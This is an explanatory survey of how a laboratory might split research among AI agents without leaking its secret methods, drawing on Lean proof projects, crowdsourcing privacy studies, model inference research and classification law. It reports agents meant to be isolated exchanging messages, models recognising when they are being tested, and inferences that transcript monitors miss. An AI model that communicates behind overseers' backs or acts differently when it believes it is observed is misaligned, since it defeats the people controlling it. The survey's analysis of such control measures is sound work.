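Mathematics has the clearest examples of small, self-contained pieces of research. In 2023, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved a case of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which is about sets of numbers or similar objects that grow little when you add their members together. Tao then organized volunteers to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They finished the proof of the main result in about three weeks.

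The volunteers worked from a "blueprint", a document that divided the proof into definitions and lemmas (smaller results used to prove the main one) and showed which depended on which. One lemma states that, for a certain kind of distance between random quantities, the distance from X to Y is never more than the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y. A volunteer can prove this from the definition without knowing how the main argument uses it. If Lean accepts the proof, nobody needs to trust the volunteer or reread the proof.

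This division was possible because the mathematicians had already discovered the proof, including which lemmas would lead to the theorem, before the project started. The blueprint stated every lemma and explained in ordinary mathematical language why it was true, so the volunteers only had to divide the work of checking it. Someone trying to steal the proof would have needed only the blueprint, because a mathematician could follow it without any of the Lean code.

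*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that look for new proofs. A mathematician discusses the problem with a coordinating agent and approves a research question and goals. Agents in charge of separate "workstreams" then each receive the question, one goal and any special instructions. They all write to shared files, which include a record of failed attempts.

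On a set of very hard mathematics problems, the system solved 48%, compared with 19% for the model it was built on. The system also had extra tools, reviewing agents and no token limit, so the comparison doesn't show what the sharing contributed.

In one case, the mathematician Semon Rezchikov asked for a technical result he needed in his research and supplied relevant papers. An agent gathered the important points and passed them, with the problem, to a separate call to Gemini Deep Think, which found a proof. A worker given only selected context thus made a discovery while handling one piece of a larger project. But Rezchikov had already worked out which result would help him, and he knew the field well enough to state it precisely.

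Another case needed knowledge from several sources. Marc Lackenby asked whether every finite group, a type of algebraic structure, can be defined by a finite list of rules such that removing any one makes the group infinite. One workstream tried to prove this and another tried to disprove it. An agent wrote a proof, and a reviewing agent found a gap in it. Lackenby read both the proof and the objection and realized he knew how to fill the gap. He might have missed this if he had seen only a verdict that the proof had failed.

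### The evidence by stage of research

The table sorts these results by stage. AgentRxiv and Chen and colleagues' experiment changed what agents could read before they chose and designed their next experiment, so we can't tell from them which of the two stages got worse.

| Stage | How the systems did it | Evidence on restricted context |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | People set the overall question; agents often chose what to try next | Agents without earlier findings made less progress |
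| Designing experiments | Agents usually designed their own | The same comparisons |
| Implementing | Agents did well with access to the whole project | No comparison |
| Running and scoring | A separate program scored models without the method | Worked with little context, but no comparison |
| Diagnosing failures | Agents read their own logs and code | No controlled comparison |
| Interpreting | Agents often drew poor conclusions, even with wide access | A reviewer with only the paper found many faults, but no comparison |

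None of these comparisons gave the same implementation, diagnosis or interpretation task to one agent with full context and another with only a fragment, and none had an agent choose a project's overall question without seeing its results. The software projects at least suggest that small implementation assignments can work when agents can look up whatever else they need.

It may be harder to limit what an agent sees when it has to diagnose a failure. Wen and colleagues give the example of a method that scores badly because its training became unstable. A search program that receives only the score might abandon the whole approach. An agent that reads the training logs could notice the instability, change a setting and run the method again. But to do that, it needs a detailed record of how the method trains a model, which is much of what a laboratory would want to keep secret.

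## What workers can infer about the whole from their piece

An agent learns more about a secret method from a training log than from a routine sorting task. To compare such cases, a laboratory needs to measure how much each one discloses. The measure has to account for what the reader already knew, because an expert can learn much more than a newcomer from the same transcript.

### Disclosure in bits

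Suppose an outsider knows only that a laboratory's training method is one of 16 equally likely recipes. The recipes differ in four yes-or-no choices: whether the method puts easy documents first, repeats hard ones, includes text written by another model, and ends with a second pass over the best documents. Each choice adds one bit of uncertainty, so the outsider has 4 bits in total. In general, the uncertainty among n equally likely candidates is log₂ n bits.

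An agent that prepares the data has to know the first two choices. Knowing them narrows the 16 possible recipes to four, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. If a second agent's piece reveals the other two choices, a thief with both transcripts has the whole recipe.

The bits in different pieces don't always add up this way. A second piece adds nothing if it repeats the first, and some pieces reveal more together than separately. When the three teams in the earlier example split their counts into random numbers, any two pieces of a count revealed nothing about it, but all three gave the exact figure.

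Now suppose the data agent is an expert who already knows from published work how the last two choices must go. It starts with four candidate recipes instead of 16, and the same piece leaves only one. The piece removes 2 bits of uncertainty for both agents, but the newcomer still has four recipes to choose between. An expert may also get more bits from the same text. For example, a newcomer may mistake code that scores every document with a smaller model for routine housekeeping, while an expert may know that only a few training methods need such a score.

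A reader who was already 90% sure of a choice gains only about half a bit on average from learning it, but a count of visible decisions would give that choice full weight. A thief also may not need every bit of information, because someone with four candidates left can train a small model with each and keep the best.

We can't calculate an exact figure for real research because nobody can list every recipe a laboratory might be using. A cruder test is to show someone a piece and count how often they pick the right whole from several candidates. Researchers have done this with photographs.

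### Recognizing a face from a fragment

*CrowdMask* (Kaur, Gordon and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to protect people who send photographs to online workers for help. A blind person might photograph several cards and ask which one is the library card, without realizing that a credit card is also in the picture. Of 47,005 photographs sent to one such service, 7.4% contained personal information such as a face, a name or an address. Kaur and colleagues had other workers find and cover the private information first, without seeing it whole.

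They first tested how much workers could learn from a fragment. Workers saw all or part of a face, then had to pick out the same person, in a different photograph, from a line-up of six. They were right around 60% of the time after seeing the whole face, 13% after seeing a third of the image and 7.9% after seeing a sixteenth. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time, so the fragments don't seem to have helped workers identify the person. But the test was small. It used a single face, and only about 15 workers saw thirds of it.

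Workers could often tell what kind of thing they were looking at from much less. Everyone shown a fifth of a face recognized it as a face, but only 40% of those shown a tenth did. A tenth of a credit card was enough for 70% to recognize it. Over a range of sizes, workers could therefore spot a face without learning whose it was, because the two tasks required different information. An agent may likewise be able to count the factual claims in documents without learning what is secret in them, but it can't explain why a secret method failed without learning about the method.

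CrowdMask starts with 16 small segments of a photograph. Workers cover anything that looks private. New workers then see six larger segments with those parts already covered, and then three that are larger still. For example, workers cover a name badge at the first stage, before anyone sees a segment large enough to show the face above it.

With small segments alone, workers covered 62% of the private content. With all three sizes they covered 95%, although part of the gain may come from giving every area three chances of being covered instead of one. Only 38% of what they covered was private. The masked photographs were still useful, at least for simple questions. A new group of workers looked at three of them and answered questions such as how many pieces of paper a man was holding, and 90% answered correctly. Kaur and colleagues didn't report how many could answer correctly from the originals.

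Workers were best at covering sensitive information in a photograph when they knew the purpose of the task. When they were told only to cover sensitive information, they disagreed about what counted. When they were also given examples of what to hide, they usually covered more than half of the picture. They did best when the instructions also included examples of what to leave alone and the question that somebody would later ask about the photograph. A small amount of well-chosen context helped them, as it helped the online workers who assisted with other people's writing, but here that context revealed the purpose of the whole task.

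The workers were also good at guessing what lay outside their segment. Someone who sees a person's shoulders can expect a face just above. Kaur and colleagues asked workers which neighbouring segments probably contained private content. About 95% of the segments they picked did, and they found about 93% of all the neighbouring segments with private content. CrowdMask uses these guesses to cover some segments before anyone has looked at them. The risk for a laboratory is that a worker may learn something about the next piece without receiving it. However, the workers predicted only that something private was there, not what it looked like.

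Covering private details may be unusually easy to divide among workers. In *Privacy-Preserving Face Redaction Using Crowdsourcing*, Alshaibani, Carrell and colleagues call the job tedious but "context-independent", and few people would describe research that way. Even reading a single word can require context. In another experiment, workers who saw a handwritten "fun" on its own most often read it as "gun". With the rest of the sentence, they would probably have read the word correctly, but they would also have learned what the letter was about.

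### Workers who pool their pieces

That handwriting test comes from *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2014), which distinguishes three ways workers can leak information. Some material, such as an intimate photograph, does harm as soon as anyone sees it. Other material, such as a credit card number, does harm only if a dishonest worker sees it. In the third case, which the paper calls reconstruction, each piece is harmless alone, but combining the pieces does harm.

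The harm from reconstruction may accelerate as pieces accumulate, because each new piece makes the earlier ones more informative, or it may stay near zero until the last necessary piece arrives. For example, a postal code, a gender and a date of birth each fit many people, but the three together identify 87% of people in the United States. Picking one person out of 300 million takes about 28 bits. Gender supplies 1 bit, and the postal code and date of birth can each supply up to about 15, since each has tens of thousands of possible values.

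Dividing a task therefore protects it from a single curious worker but not from a group. Lasecki and colleagues tested how easily an outsider could assemble such a group on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They posted a job that asked workers to do a second job, which appeared to come from a different employer, and report what they saw. In total, 1,140 people took part in this and a related experiment.

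One job asked workers to bring back information from a second job. When the second job contained nothing to bring back, 74% of workers completed the first. When it showed an obviously fake credit card, 62% copied out the card's details, and when the card looked real, 33% did. *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2015) again found that about a third of workers would hand over material from someone else's job.

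These figures don't carry over directly to AI workers. Two-thirds of the people did not copy the realistic card, so someone collecting the pieces would have many gaps. Copies of one model are likely to respond more alike than people do, so a request might fail with nearly all of them or succeed with nearly all.

A laboratory that cuts off communication between its agents to stop them from pooling what they see has to check that this works. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages. If a laboratory can't rule this out, it should work out what its agents could learn as a group as well as what each one sees.

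Lasecki and colleagues also work through an example of the trade-off between accuracy and exposure when several workers vote on an answer. Each added worker improves accuracy by less than the one before, but raises the expected exposure by the same amount. When accuracy and exposure are weighted equally, the best number of workers in their example is 11. A laboratory that cares more about secrecy would use fewer.

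### What models infer from fragments

Language models can combine fragments that never appear together in one document. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5, an older model, on documents giving distances between well-known cities and Paris, which was called only "City 50337". A single distance, such as 16,900 km from Sydney, fits a whole circle of places on the globe. A second normally leaves the two points where two circles cross, and a third usually settles which is right, so identifying the city requires combining several documents.

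In one task, a model trained on about 5,000 slightly inaccurate distances for each of five hidden cities. It then had to name each city without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. It was right 56% of the time on average, and could also answer questions about the local food. In another task, models trained on the results of individual coin flips, and the probabilities they later gave showed whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time, a difference that takes at least 122 flips to detect with 90% confidence. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted.

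GPT-3.5 failed to identify the cities when it received up to 200 of the distances in its prompt. Agents usually receive their pieces this way too. But Treutlein and colleagues didn't let the model reason in writing, and they didn't try to get the best performance they could from prompting. A current agent with a code editor could write a short program to find the city from a few distances. A laboratory can therefore take little reassurance from GPT-3.5's failure about what its own agents can infer from their prompts.

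Because models can make such inferences through training, deleting each agent after its task may not keep the fragments separate. If a laboratory keeps the transcripts and later trains a new model on them, that model could combine fragments that no agent ever saw together. Treutlein and colleagues consider this ability unreliable, and thought the models of 2024 unlikely to manage it in realistic settings, where the hidden facts are more complex and most documents are irrelevant. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to draw conclusions about new examples. A laboratory could avoid the risk by keeping the project's transcripts out of later training.

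Researchers have better measurements of a simpler inference, whether a conversation comes from a test or from real use. They usually report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and found scores of up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

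That later study tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, and they scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that larger models recognize tests better. A piece that reveals little to today's agents may therefore reveal more to later ones, or to a thief who kept a copy and uses a later model to analyze it.

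These scores probably overstate what models notice unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly whether each transcript was a test. A yes-or-no answer also gives at most one bit of information. If tests and real conversations are equally common and a model is right 80% of the time, it gains only about 0.28 bits. Identifying one recipe among thousands is much harder. But some models infer more than whether they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often understood the precise purpose of an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend).

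Models also respond to cues that nobody intended. In the study by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, every model rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by five other models. The writer's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. In a divided project, a worker could similarly infer which tasks belong together from file names, formatting or the style of the instructions, even if no instruction contains a secret.

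Checking transcripts for signs that an agent has guessed the project would miss some cases, because a model can make an inference without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that it differed detectably between test prompts and real ones in all six. Someone who steals the transcripts can also ask an expert or a stronger model what they imply, whether or not the original agent guessed anything.

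### Secret combinations of harmless facts

Governments faced this problem long before AI. In the United States, *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs classified information. Section 1.7(e) allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that itself qualifies for classification and that the individual items do not reveal.

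In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter first published as an article in 1992 under an earlier classification order, Quist objects that classifying a compilation of unclassified items often protects nothing. If the items are public, an adversary can make the same compilation. He prefers what classification officers call the keystone principle, which requires at least one part of a divided secret to stay classified.

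In the example of the 16 recipes, locking up either agent's transcript leaves a thief with four possible recipes. With the three teams' random numbers, locking up any one piece of a count protects the whole count. But if any of several sets of transcripts would reveal the recipe, the laboratory has to guard at least one transcript from each set. If a project's agents all read the same shared notes, it has to guard everything.

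Quist also argues that unclassified items do no damage, so any number of them must add up to zero damage. But reconstruction shows that pieces that are harmless separately can be harmful together. In such cases, Quist says, somebody was wrong to declare the pieces harmless. He thinks officials should judge each item as if its reader were highly qualified in the field and knew everything related that was already public. This standard is much stricter than asking what a newly started agent could infer from its instructions, and it suits a laboratory better because a thief chooses who reads the stolen transcripts.

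It can be hard to say when a collection of information reveals too much. Quist describes a hypothetical rule under which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. Officials would still have to decide whether to classify a list of 23, or of 498. A laboratory would have the same difficulty deciding how many transcripts one employee may read.

The US Department of Defense once classified lists of research reports, although every title on them was unclassified, because the lists showed where its research was heading. An orchestrator's list of tasks could likewise show where a laboratory's research is heading, even if it included none of the results.

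American courts have accepted a broad version of this reasoning, often called the mosaic theory. In a 1978 case, a court described intelligence gathering as "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work. But almost any fact could be part of some mosaic, and outsiders can rarely show that a particular one isn't. A laboratory that applied the theory fully would have to withhold nearly everything from its workers, including context that reveals almost nothing.

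The two approaches conflicted when a newspaper reporter asked the US Army for readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. Under Army regulations, the ratings of a single unit were unclassified, and a district court ordered the Army to release the full set, noting that different people could each ask for one unit's ratings. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1982. By then the Army had changed its regulation to classify the ratings of single units as well, as the keystone principle would have required from the start.

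The executive order covers only information that the US government owns, controls or has had produced for it, so it wouldn't normally apply to a company's training recipe. Trade secret law is more relevant. As Quist explains, a combination of publicly known parts can be a trade secret if the combination is unique and gives its owner a competitive advantage. A training recipe could qualify even if every technique in it came from a published paper. The company would then need to protect any transcript that showed how the techniques fit together, though not the individual techniques.

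### Quality and disclosure on the same task

None of the studies discussed here measured both how much context workers need and how much they disclose on the same research task. Kaur and colleagues came closest, but they used photographs and tested in separate experiments whether workers could recognize a face and whether masked pictures were still useful. The studies of research agents measured only how good the results were, though researchers could run a line-up test on the same agents' transcripts.
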